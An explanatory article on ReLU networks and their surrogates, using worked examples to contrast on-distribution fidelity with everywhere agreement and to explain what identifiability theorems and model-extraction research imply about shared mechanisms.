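# On-distribution and everywhere agreement between neural networks, and what each shows about mechanism

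## ReLU networks, surrogates and mechanisms

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts over many examples until the outputs are good enough. A person can inspect every weight and still have little idea how the network arrives at an answer. A common response is to fit a surrogate, a simpler or more readable model that reproduces the outputs of the trained network (the original model) or of one of its parts. If a surrogate matches the original model on all the test data, does it also show how the original model works?

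Much of what researchers report about the insides of language models depends on the answer. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that when someone describes a neuron that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the neuron is often in a network that replaces part of the language model, not in the model itself.

Test data contain only the sort of inputs a model normally receives. To conclude that two networks share a mechanism because they agree on those inputs, one must assume that they also agree on other inputs, and that networks which agree on every input work the same way inside. Mathematicians can examine both assumptions exactly for ReLU networks, a widely used type, and can do so by hand in small cases.

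### Neurons, layers and linear regions

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. With inputs x1 and x2, weights 1 and −2, and a bias of 3, the sum is x1 − 2·x2 + 3. The neuron then applies an activation function to this sum. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), written ReLU(z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(4) is 4 and ReLU(−4) is 0. A neuron is on when its sum is positive and off when it is negative.

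Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the network's inputs, each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer only computes weighted sums. The layers before the last are called hidden layers. Without the ReLU, stacking layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

When the on or off state of every neuron is fixed, the network computes a single linear function of the inputs plus a constant, because each neuron that is on passes its sum along unchanged and each neuron that is off contributes zero. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a product of matrices, in which a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros between one layer's weight matrix and the next records which neurons are on. A set of inputs on which every ReLU keeps its state is called a linear region, and the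 whole network is piecewise linear, with one formula for each region. According to *REALM* (2026), the number of regions grows rapidly with depth, and a trained network may have an on/off pattern that is nearly unique to each input.

Papers define "linear region" in different ways. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reviews several definitions and the inconsistencies they have caused. One definition uses the on/off pattern, as above, and another uses the part of input space where the output follows one formula. The two usually give the same regions, but they differ when, for example, a whole layer is off, because neurons in earlier layers can then switch without affecting the output.

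Regions meet where a neuron switches. A neuron's critical points are the inputs at which its sum is exactly zero, and together these points form its critical hyperplane. The slope of the network's output generally jumps at a critical point. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) notes that the gradient is well defined everywhere else. A first-layer neuron's critical hyperplane is flat, so it is a straight line if the network has two inputs and a plane if it has three.

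Deeper neurons have bent ones. Liu and colleagues give a small network with two inputs whose first layer has three neurons, with sums x1 + x2 + 1, x1 − x2 − 2 and 0.5·x1 + 2·x2 − 5. A neuron in the second layer takes 2 times the first output, minus 4 times the second, minus the third, minus 2. Near the origin only the first of the three is on, so the deeper neuron's sum is 2·(x1 + x2 + 1) − 2, and its critical points lie on the line x1 + x2 = 0. Follow that line to the point (1, −1). There the neuron with sum x1 − x2 − 2 switches on, and the critical points continue along a different line, x1 − 3·x2 = 4. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, use the fact that such a surface can bend only where it meets the critical hyperplane of a neuron in an earlier layer. (The word "hyperplane" is still fair. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) defines it in the space of the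 neuron's own inputs, the outputs of the layer before, and in that space it is flat at any depth.)

### A network with two neurons

A network with one hidden layer of two neurons is enough to show how a surrogate can be perfect on the data and wrong elsewhere:

f(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 − 2·x2 + 3) − ReLU(3·x1 + x2 − 6)

Its two critical hyperplanes are the lines x1 − 2·x2 + 3 = 0 and 3·x1 + x2 − 6 = 0. They cross once and cut the plane into four linear regions.

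| First neuron | Second neuron | Formula for f | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 2·x1 − 4·x2 + 6 | f(0.5, 0.5) = 5 |
| on | on | −x1 − 5·x2 + 12 | f(3, 0) = 9 |
| off | off | 0 | f(0, 2) = 0 |
| off | on | −3·x1 − x2 + 6 | f(1, 4) = −1 |

Suppose that natural inputs always lie in the unit square, where x1 and x2 both run from 0 to 1. (They might be the brightness of two pixels.) On this square, the first neuron's sum is smallest at (0, 1), where it equals 1, so the neuron is always on. The second neuron's sum is largest at (1, 1), where it equals −2, so that neuron is always off. The square therefore lies inside one linear region, where f equals 2·x1 − 4·x2 + 6.

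Fitting a linear surrogate to data from the square gives exactly this formula, and its error stays at zero however many more test points are drawn from the same square. At (3, 0), though, the linear formula gives 12, while the network gives 2·6 − 3 = 9. The difference of 3 is the output of the second neuron, which has no counterpart in the surrogate. An extraction attack, which reconstructs a network from its outputs on chosen inputs, would also have to query beyond the line 3·x1 + x2 − 6 = 0 to detect that neuron.

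This case is extreme by construction, since real data rarely fit inside a single linear region.

### Kinds of surrogate

*Faithful to What?* (2025) fits linear surrogates to the predictions of trained networks and scores each by how much of the variation in those predictions it reproduces. Some surrogates matched the network closely by this measure but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models, and in several cases they were much less accurate than a linear model trained directly on the data.

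Distillation produces more elaborate surrogates by training a second model, the student, on the outputs of the first. The student is often a smaller network that takes less compute to run, but it can also be a model that a person can read. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes ELUDE, which distills an image classifier into a linear classifier over labeled concepts. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) used a decision tree whose branches are weighted by probabilities. They chose a tree because a person can follow its decisions from the top down, whereas a network spreads what it has learned over many neurons in many layers, which makes a particular classification hard to explain. Their tree also generalized better than one learned from the training data alone. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial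 Optimization* (2026), a survey, includes rule lists as another option and distinguishes surrogates from pruned networks because a surrogate may belong to a different class of model. *SymTorch* (2026) replaces parts of a network with short equations, and for some networks trained on physical systems these equations were the known force laws.

A low-rank version keeps the network's layout but replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thin ones. A 1,000-by-1,000 table has a million entries, while a 1,000-by-20 table and a 20-by-1,000 table have 40,000 in total. People usually do this to save memory and computing time. Even if the outputs hardly change, the original layer may have used more than 20 combinations of its inputs.

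For language models the surrogate that matters most at present is probably the transcoder. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, which are small networks with one hidden layer. The neurons in an MLP tend to respond to several unrelated things, and this makes them hard to label. A transcoder is a sparse surrogate for the MLP, trained to predict the layer's output from its input. Ladner and Althoff write it as

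TC(h) = W_dec · φ(W_enc · h + b_enc) + b_dec

Here h is the layer's input, W_enc and W_dec are weight matrices, b_enc and b_dec are biases, and φ is the ReLU or a similar function. Apart from its size, this is the same construction as the two-neuron example. The hidden units, or features, far outnumber the entries of h, and a penalty during training keeps all but a few of them at zero for any input. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for something a person can name.

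Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model in this way, using transcoders whose features can also contribute to later layers. Their versions had between 300,000 and 10 million features, of which roughly a hundred were active at each position in the text. A full graph of how the active features influence one another was still too large to read, so the team pruned it, typically to a tenth of its nodes, which reduced the behavior it explained by about 20%. The largest version agreed with the original model about the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) on half of the test prompts. The team had excluded easy prompts from this test, keeping only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. They also warned that their replacement might use different mechanisms from the original model.

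Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) have since cast doubt on whether transcoders are needed at all. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, they examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that around half of the feature activity in late layers came from features that track a single neuron of the original MLP. If that holds more widely, the neurons that researchers gave up trying to interpret may be more readable than they thought.

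### What a mechanism is

A network's mechanism consists of the intermediate quantities it computes and how each depends on earlier ones. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this as a set of variables, each with a function that sets its value from the others. The network's behavior is only the function from its inputs to its outputs.

Bubble sort and merge sort return the same output for every list but compute it differently. Bubble sort goes through a list from left to right, swaps any two neighbors that are in the wrong order, and repeats until nothing needs swapping. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half, and then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their two front elements. Given the list 4, 1, 3, 2, bubble sort holds 1, 3, 2, 4 after its first pass. Merge sort never holds that list; just before the final merge, it has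 1, 4 in one half and 2, 3 in the other. Both return 1, 2, 3, 4.

We can show the difference by intervening partway through. If we swap the first two elements after bubble sort's first pass, it continues from 3, 1, 2, 4, and the next pass sorts the list. If we make the same swap just before merge sort's final merge, the first half becomes 4, 1, and merge sort returns 2, 3, 4, 1. We could not have found this difference by comparing the algorithms' outputs, however many input lists we tried.

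Trained networks also produce the same behavior in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock). They found that small changes to the training settings or starting weights led networks to learn different algorithms from the same training set. Some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

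A surrogate fitted only to a network's outputs is not guaranteed to share its mechanism. Geiger and colleagues make this point about LIME, a popular method that fits a readable model to a network's behavior near one input. By design, LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave identically, whatever goes on inside them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the point more generally. It treats every explanation as a surrogate that answers a chosen set of questions, and argues that several different explanations fit equally well if those questions are only about inputs and outputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, raises the same concern about transcoders under the name mechanistic faithfulness, and also introduces it with the example of sorting algorithms.

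### Changes of weights that never alter the function

A ReLU network's function does not uniquely determine its weights, even though ReLU networks, unlike sorting programs, all have the same rigid form. Two kinds of change to the weights never alter the function.

Reordering the neurons in any hidden layer leaves the network's function unchanged, provided each neuron keeps its own incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. In the example network, this amounts to swapping the two terms of the sum. Even a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings.

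The other is rescaling. If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the term 2·ReLU(x1 − 2·x2 + 3) becomes 0.2·ReLU(10·x1 − 20·x2 + 30). Both give 12 at (3, 0), and they agree at every other input because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. For a network with one hidden layer, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states that a neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights a can be replaced by one with c·w, c·b and a/c. The factor c must be positive. With c = −1, the rule would require ReLU(−4), which is 0, to equal −ReLU(4), which is −4. Reordering works with any activation function, but rescaling depends on the identity ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z), and *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points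 out that this property fails for smooth S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid and tanh.

Neither change alters the mechanism in any way that matters. The rescaled neuron has the same critical hyperplane as before, since 10·x1 − 20·x2 + 30 is zero exactly where x1 − 2·x2 + 3 is, and it makes the same contribution to the output. Researchers therefore ignore both changes when they ask whether a network is identifiable, meaning that its function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling neurons. Rolnick and Körding show that some ReLU networks are not identifiable, because their weights can be changed in other ways without changing the function.

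## What it means for two models to agree

The linear surrogate for the two-neuron network matches it at every point of the unit square but gives a different output at (3, 0). Whether the two models agree depends on which inputs count and how close two outputs must be to match. Papers on surrogates and papers on extraction attacks make different choices about both.

### From a test set to every input

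The weakest claim of agreement covers only a finite sample of N inputs, on which we run both models and count the matches. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), a paper on extraction attacks, defines fidelity as the share of examples in a given dataset on which the surrogate and the original model give the same answer.

A claim about a distribution is stronger. It concerns the probability that the models match on a new input from the same source, which a sample can only estimate. If two models disagree on 0.03% of inputs, they will still agree on all of 10,000 random test inputs about 5% of the time. Agreement on all 10,000 is therefore good evidence that the disagreement rate is below about 0.03%. It is no evidence about inputs that the source almost never produces, and a larger sample from the same source does not help much with those.

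A claim that two models agree on a region covers every input in it, however unlikely. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) studies two kinds of agreement between ReLU networks. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a region if their outputs differ by less than ε at every point, and top-1 equivalent if they give their highest score to the same class at every point. Matching outputs on samples cannot establish either property, so each requires a proof. The paper shows that deciding top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, as earlier work had shown for ε-equivalence, so no known method is fast for every pair of networks.

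Everywhere agreement is region agreement where the region is the whole input space. The linear surrogate agrees with the two-neuron network on a region, but not everywhere.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts the goals of extraction attacks into three types. Here, O is the original model and Ô is the copy.

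- Task accuracy is the probability that Ô gives the correct label, over inputs and labels from the task. O does not appear in this definition.
- Fidelity needs a distribution of inputs and a similarity function that decides whether two outputs match. It is the probability that Ô(x) and O(x) match when x comes from that distribution.
- Functionally equivalent extraction requires Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input x.

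A copy can be as accurate as the original model and still disagree with it on many inputs. If each is right on 90% of inputs but they are never wrong on the same one, they agree on only 80%. A copy with perfect fidelity repeats all of the original's mistakes. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) replaced one MLP in small image classifiers with a surrogate. In one group of classifiers, accuracy fell by only 1.24 percentage points, but the surrogate changed the labels of about 7% of the test images.

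Functional equivalence implies perfect fidelity on every distribution. The reverse inference fails, because a fidelity score belongs to the distribution that produced it.

### Tolerance, failure rate and the choice of region

Computers round numbers, so an extraction attack cannot hope for exact equality. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* therefore uses a looser definition. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S if

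Pr over x in S of [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the tolerance and δ is the failure rate. The two-neuron network's linear surrogate is wrong in two corners of a larger square, where x1 and x2 run from 0 to 2 and all points are equally likely. The second neuron switches on in one corner, and the first neuron switches off in the other. Together, the two corners make up 11/48 of the area.

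| Set S | Tolerance ε | Failure rate δ |
|---|---|---|
| Square of side 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Square of side 2 | 0 | about 23% |
| Square of side 2 | 1 | about 6% |
| Square of side 2 | 2 | 0 |

All four rows describe the same pair of models. The definition also does not specify how x in S is chosen. Hasan and Vassilev restate the definition with an explicit distribution and an explicit measure of the difference between outputs, so that it also covers on-distribution agreement.

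*Cryptanalytic Extraction* shows how much the choice of S matters. Its introduction describes S as the cube in which every input lies between 0 and 1, the usual range for pixels. Its results section uses a ball around the origin whose radius equals the number of inputs, because this is large enough to include both sides of every neuron. For an image of 784 pixels, the ball has a radius of 784, while the farthest corner of the cube is only 28 from the origin.

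The attack's reported failure rate of one in a billion comes from running both models on a billion random points. Checking that the failure rate is exactly zero is NP-hard, so the researchers computed upper bounds on the error. For one network with 1,110 parameters, the two models' outputs agreed to within 2^−31.7 on the sampled points and were guaranteed to agree to within 2^−23.4 on all of S. The guaranteed figure is about 300 times larger, but still below one ten-millionth.

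### Labels, probabilities and raw outputs

At (3, 0), where the two-neuron network gives 9 and its linear surrogate 12, the labels match if a positive output means "yes". If the raw outputs count, the surrogate is off by 3. Liu and colleagues divide the error by the original model's output, which makes it one third. (Their measure breaks down at (0, 2), where the network's output is 0 and the surrogate's is −2.)

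A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, turns the scores into probabilities, and reports the class with the highest probability. The last two steps discard information. Adding 5 to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a model that gives a label 51% probability reports the same label as one that gives it 99%. Two models can therefore agree on labels but not on probabilities, or on probabilities but not on raw scores. Jagielski and colleagues compare only labels when they measure fidelity.

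Correlation between outputs is another common measure of agreement, and it can mislead in a different way. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes/no questions about short passages. For the median pair of models, the squared correlation between how strongly each leaned toward "yes" was 0.718. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and compared how far each deletion moved the two models' answers. The median squared correlation for these changes was only 0.451, so models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences.

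However, part of that gap comes from pooling all the questions. The two figures were 0.498 and 0.428 among questions whose correct answer is "yes", and 0.407 and 0.429 among those whose correct answer is "no". Much of the original 0.718 came from both models being able to tell the "yes" questions from the "no" questions.

### Natural images fill almost none of the pixel cube

Natural test data can miss whole parts of a model. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks, gives the example of a decision tree with branches that no test input reaches. It recommends also testing on uniformly random inputs when someone claims to have recovered a model's whole function. For image models, these random inputs can miss the parts of the function that matter for natural images, because uniformly random pixels almost never form a natural image.

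Suppose that natural images have 784 pixels, and that 100 pixels along the border are always black, with value 0. Let s be the sum of those 100 values. Take any network f and add one neuron to it:

g(x) = f(x) + ReLU(10 − s)

On every natural image, s is 0, so g is too high by 10. In an image of random pixels, s is close to 50 and the new neuron is off. The part of the cube where s is below 10 has a volume of at most 10^100/100!, or about 10^−58. The two networks are exactly equal everywhere else in the cube, so a test on a billion random points would find no error.

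Photographs without a black border have other regularities that random pixels lack, such as neighboring pixels of similar brightness. Jagielski and colleagues say that natural inputs are concentrated on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, which makes high fidelity much easier to reach than functional equivalence.

They also prove that a small region can be very hard to find by querying. A ReLU network with 3k neurons in its first layer can output zero everywhere except where k chosen pixels all fall in narrow ranges. If each pixel has 256 possible values, the exception can be as small as one part in 256^k of the input space. A query that returns zero rules out only one possible location, so with five pixels an attacker may need about a trillion queries. Trained networks are probably easier to search than this, but an attack that works on all networks would have to work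 on this one too.

### Copies of a clothing classifier

Jagielski and colleagues showed in an experiment how much a fidelity score can change with the inputs. They used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They trained an original classifier, labeled a set of images with its predictions, and trained copies on those labels.

The team controlled two sources of randomness in training: the starting weights and the order of the training examples. For each source, a copy used either the same seed as the original or a different one. They repeated each run ten times and measured how often the models gave the same label on ordinary test images, uniform noise, and adversarial images. The adversarial images were test images with each pixel shifted by up to 25 of 255 brightness levels in the direction that most increases the original classifier's error.

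| Inputs | Same starting weights and order | Same order only | Same starting weights only | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial images | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Uniform noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Even copies with the same starting weights and the same order of training data fell short of 100% agreement. They differed only in the graphics processors' arithmetic, which can vary slightly from run to run. On test images, controlling the randomness made almost no difference. The models were about 90% accurate on these images, so 93% agreement is less impressive than it may sound. The disagreements were concentrated on unusual images. By some measures of how typical an image is of its class, nearly all of the 90 trained models agreed about the more typical half of the test set.

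Adversarial images target the original classifier's weak points, so we should expect agreement to drop on them. On noise, a classifier may give most inputs the same label. Two unrelated classifiers that both label 70% of noise images "bag" would agree about half the time by chance, so 60% agreement may not be far above chance. Still, the results on the test images alone would have revealed little about how the copies behave on other inputs.

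### What a high fidelity score leaves out

A surrogate can also miss something important even on the natural distribution. In *Faithful to What?*, a network that predicts medical insurance costs accounts for 87% of the variation in them, and a linear model trained directly on the same data accounts for 78%. A linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions reproduces 92% of the variation in those predictions but accounts for only 67% of the variation in actual costs.

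The network outperforms the plain linear model by nine percentage points, and a surrogate with 92% fidelity leaves 8% of the variation in the network's predictions unexplained. Most of what makes the network better than the linear model can lie within that 8%. Someone who studies the surrogate to learn why the network predicts so well may therefore miss most of the explanation.

Fidelity can also stay constant while the models' relative accuracy reverses. In the same paper, a network was trained to predict California house prices on data from the middle 80% of the income range. The linear surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top tenth, which was excluded from training. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range but 0.086 smaller in the top tenth, where the network's predictions were much worse.

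### An argument from outputs to mechanism

A high fidelity score and an identifiability theorem seem to combine into a short argument:

1. The surrogate agrees with the original model.
2. Networks that agree have the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling neurons.
3. So the surrogate has the same mechanism as the original model.

"Agree" means different things in the two claims. The evidence for the claim about the surrogate is normally on-distribution agreement, which means that outputs match on natural inputs, up to some tolerance and failure rate. The claim about weights is true only of networks that agree everywhere or on a large region, and only under further conditions.

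We can see the gap without leaving the two-neuron example. Replace its second neuron to get

2·ReLU(x1 − 2·x2 + 3) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 5)

This network has the same layout as the original. On the unit square, x1 + x2 − 5 is at most −3, so the new neuron is always off there, just like the one it replaced. The two networks agree exactly on every natural input, but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. Repairing the argument would require showing that the surrogate matches the original model far beyond natural inputs, or proving that natural inputs are enough to determine the weights.

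If two networks have the same layout and their weights differ only by reordering and rescaling, their mechanisms are essentially the same. We can't use this argument for a decision tree, which has no such weights to compare, or for a transcoder, which has far more hidden units than the MLP it replaces. For surrogates like these, we would have to infer the same mechanism directly from the same function, and that inference already fails for the two sorting algorithms.

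## What identifiability theorems require of the inputs

Mathematicians have proved that agreement determines the weights for several classes of ReLU network. The easiest way to understand the conditions in their theorems is to recover a few weights by hand.

### Reading weights from kinks

Suppose we know the two-neuron network's output at every point of the plane, but none of its weights. The output has a kink, a sudden change of slope, along two straight lines and nowhere else. One line is x1 − 2·x2 + 3 = 0, so some neuron has incoming weights and a bias in the proportions 1, −2 and 3. The size of the kink gives its outgoing weight. Where both neurons are off, the output is 0, and across the line it becomes 2·x1 − 4·x2 + 6. The slopes change by (2, −4), which is 2 times (1, −2), so the outgoing weight is 2. The other line gives the second neuron in the same way.

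A kink does not reveal on which side of the line its neuron is on, because ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) differ only by the linear function z. Reversing a neuron therefore adds a linear function to the output. In the example, reversing either neuron or both adds something that varies with the inputs, so only the original directions fit. This can fail in other networks. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give the example

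ReLU(2·x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2)

The three sums inside the ReLUs add up to zero, so reversing all three signs leaves the function unchanged. At (3, 1), the original terms are 2, 2 and 0, and the reversed terms are 0, 0 and 4; both add up to 4.

For deeper neurons, the weights come from the bends. In the small network from Liu and colleagues, a second-layer neuron's critical points follow the line x1 + x2 = 0 as far as (1, −1) and then the line x1 − 3·x2 = 4. The slopes of its sum are therefore proportional to (1, 1) before the bend and to (1, −3) after it. At the bend, a first-layer neuron with incoming weights (1, −1) switches on, so the slopes can change only by a multiple of (1, −1). If they start as c·(1, 1), the only possibility is

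c·(1, 1) − 2c·(1, −1) = −c·(1, −3)

Before the bend, the deeper neuron receives input only from a neuron with incoming weights (1, 1), so c is the deeper neuron's weight on that input. Its weight on the neuron that switches on at the bend must then be −2c. The actual weights, 2 and −4, fit this relation. If the two critical hyperplanes did not meet, there would be no bend to measure.

### The theorems and their conditions

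Rolnick and Körding proved that, at any depth, one can use the boundaries between linear regions to recover the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and all the hidden weights, up to reordering and rescaling. Their proof has two main conditions. The output's formula must change whenever a neuron switches on or off, and the critical hyperplanes of any two connected neurons must cross. Any remaining exceptions have zero volume in the space of all weights. The crossing condition excludes networks whose weights are ambiguous. For example, if one neuron is off whenever an earlier neuron is on, the weight between them can change slightly without affecting the output.

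An earlier theorem, from *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020), requires agreement only on a bounded open region. (A region is open if every point in it is surrounded by a small ball that also lies in it.) The theorem covers layouts with one output in which no layer is wider than the one before and every hidden layer has at least two neurons. Phuong and Lampert construct a network for each such layout. Any other network with that layout that matches it on the region must have the same weights up to reordering and rescaling, unless it belongs to a set of degenerate networks with zero volume.

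The hard part of their proof is working out which layer each kink comes from. Within a limited region, a deeper neuron's critical hyperplane may not bend, which makes it look like one from the first layer. Phuong and Lampert solve this with networks in which each first-layer hyperplane starts a chain of deeper hyperplanes, each bending on the one before it. The chain has as many steps as there are later hidden layers, so the hyperplane at its start can only belong to the first layer. Their theorem guarantees that such a network exists for each layout, but it does not establish whether a particular trained network is one.

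Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give conditions that can be checked for particular networks. If two networks with the same layout agree exactly on some set of inputs, and both meet the following conditions on that set, then their weights are the same up to reordering and rescaling, so the networks agree everywhere.

- The rows of each hidden layer's weight matrix are linearly independent. No layer can then be wider than the one before, which excludes the example with three neurons and two inputs.
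- Every neuron's critical hyperplane passes through the interior of the set of values that reach its layer. Without this, ReLU(x + a) − a equals x for all x ≥ 1, whatever positive number a is.
- A neuron's switching shows in the output. This fails for ReLU(ReLU(x + a) − 1 − a), which equals ReLU(x − 1) for every positive a, because the second neuron is off when the first one switches.
- The kinks from deeper layers do not make up a complete hyperplane within the set. With a single input, where a hyperplane is just a point, they always do.

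Their example for the last condition is a pair of networks with the same layout, −ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) − 1. The networks agree everywhere, since both equal −1 for x below 0, x − 1 between 0 and 1, and 0 above 1. Their intermediate quantities differ because the first network replaces negative values of x with 0 and then caps the result at 1, while the second applies the cap first.

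These conditions require fewer crossings than Rolnick and Körding's, which require each critical hyperplane to meet those of all the neurons in the previous layer. But theirs allow layers to widen.

The most general result on layouts is from May 2026. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every layout with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weights. The word "most" in the title refers to layouts. For a given layout, the open set has positive volume but may be a tiny part of weight space. Grillo and Montúfar build their examples from layers whose critical hyperplanes are nearly parallel, and they do not show that training leads to such weights. (They also find open sets of weights that are not identifiable even though no neuron can be removed.)

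They also read Rolnick and Körding's argument as showing only that a network is unique among networks that meet the same conditions. In their reading, the argument can leave the directions of neurons in the last hidden layer undetermined, as in the three-neuron example.

### A surrogate fitted to natural data

None of these theorems requires unnatural inputs as such. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues show that if the input distribution covers a set on which both networks meet the conditions, a surrogate with exactly zero expected prediction error has the same weights as the original model, up to reordering and rescaling.

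For the two-neuron network, a square of side 2 is large enough. Both critical lines pass through its interior, and any two-neuron network that meets the conditions and matches the original exactly on that square must have the same weights. Neither line passes through the unit square, so we could replace the second neuron without changing any output there. Whether the inputs lie on both sides of every critical hyperplane therefore matters more than whether they are natural.

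Natural inputs may also not fill any region of the input space. If 100 border pixels are black in every natural image, the images have no interior in the space of 784 pixel values. A first-layer weight on a border pixel is then always multiplied by 0, so it can take any value without changing the network's output on these images. We could drop those 100 inputs and ask whether natural images determine the remaining weights. But if the images lie on a thin curved surface, as Jagielski and colleagues suggest, dropping inputs would not solve the problem.

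Non-degenerate weights are probably the easiest condition for the original model to meet. Phuong and Lampert show that weights drawn at random from a distribution with a density satisfy their condition with probability one, and training starts from such weights. But surrogates are often degenerate by design. A low-rank version of a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix may have only 20 linearly independent rows, whereas Bona-Pellissier and colleagues require all 1,000 to be independent. Pruning sets many weights to exactly zero, which can also violate such conditions.

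These theorems do not cover decision trees or transcoders, because neither shares the original model's layout. A transcoder with 10,000 ReLU features, each with its own critical hyperplane and a nonzero effect on the output, cannot agree everywhere with an MLP that has 1,000 ReLU neurons. The transcoder would have kinks along 10,000 hyperplanes and the MLP along at most 1,000. The two may still agree closely on natural inputs.

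That leaves exact equality, which no fitted surrogate of realistic size achieves. The theorems cover a difference of zero between outputs. To reach conclusions from a small difference, we would need a stronger property called inverse stability, under which networks with similar outputs have similar weights, up to reordering and rescaling. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that inverse stability fails in general, even if the outputs are close on every input. A narrow spike shows how:

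1,000·[ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.000001) + ReLU(x − 0.000002)]

This function never exceeds 0.001, so it differs very little from a network that always outputs 0. Yet it has a slope of 1,000 as it rises, which no network with three neurons and small weights can produce. We can make the spike narrower and steeper so that its height gets as close to zero as we like while the weights grow without limit.

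### What a finite sample can settle

The theorems above assume agreement on infinitely many inputs, but a test set is finite. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove that no finite set of inputs can identify all ReLU networks. They use the same kind of spike, which they call a hat function. Suppose we test a network with one input at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

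1,000·[ReLU(x − 0.42) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.45) + ReLU(x − 0.48)]

is 0 at all eleven points but reaches 30 at x = 0.45. We could put a similar hat between 0.7 and 0.8 instead, and the two networks would give identical answers on the test. Adding test points makes the gaps narrower, but a narrower hat always fits. Choosing each input after seeing the previous answers does not help either, because a run of zeros still leaves a gap somewhere.

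Sarangi and colleagues get a positive result by limiting the size of the weights and requiring only approximate agreement. Limiting the weights limits the height of a hat. For example, if no slope exceeds 10, a hat in a gap of 0.1 cannot rise above 0.5. Their theorem concerns networks with a fixed layout of L layers and q parameters, tested on random inputs from a distribution μ. If the sample is large enough, then with high probability every network with that layout that matches the original on the whole sample is close to it on μ. The sample size needed is proportional to L·q·ln(q), with a constant that depends on the desired tolerance and probability.

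"Close" here means that the root-mean-square difference over inputs drawn from μ is below the tolerance. An error of 3 on one input in 10,000, with no error elsewhere, gives a root-mean-square difference of only 0.03. The theorem gives no guarantee where μ has no inputs. If μ is uniform on the unit square, for example, the two-neuron network and the version with a replaced second neuron count as identical.

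A finite sample can do better at ruling out small changes to the weights. A network is locally identifiable from a sample if every network with nearby weights and the same outputs on the sample is a rescaled copy of it. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) gives conditions under which some finite sample achieves this for a deep network. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives a test for any given sample. A small enough change to the weights usually doesn't switch any neuron on or off for any sample input. The outputs are then linear in the products of weights along paths through the network, so one can check for changes other than rescaling that preserve the outputs by computing the rank of certain matrices. One such rank condition is necessary for local identifiability,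 and a slightly stricter one is sufficient.

The two-neuron network can be written as a1·ReLU(w1·x + b1) + a2·ReLU(w2·x + b2) + c, where each w is a pair of weights and c is an output bias, which is 0 here. It has nine parameters. Each neuron can be rescaled without changing the function, which leaves seven quantities to determine.

| Sample inputs | What their outputs determine | Quantities |
|---|---|---|
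| Any number in the unit square | a1·w1 and a1·b1 + c | 3 |
| Three more where both neurons are on | a2·w2 and a2·b2 | 3 |
| One more where both neurons are off | c | 1 |

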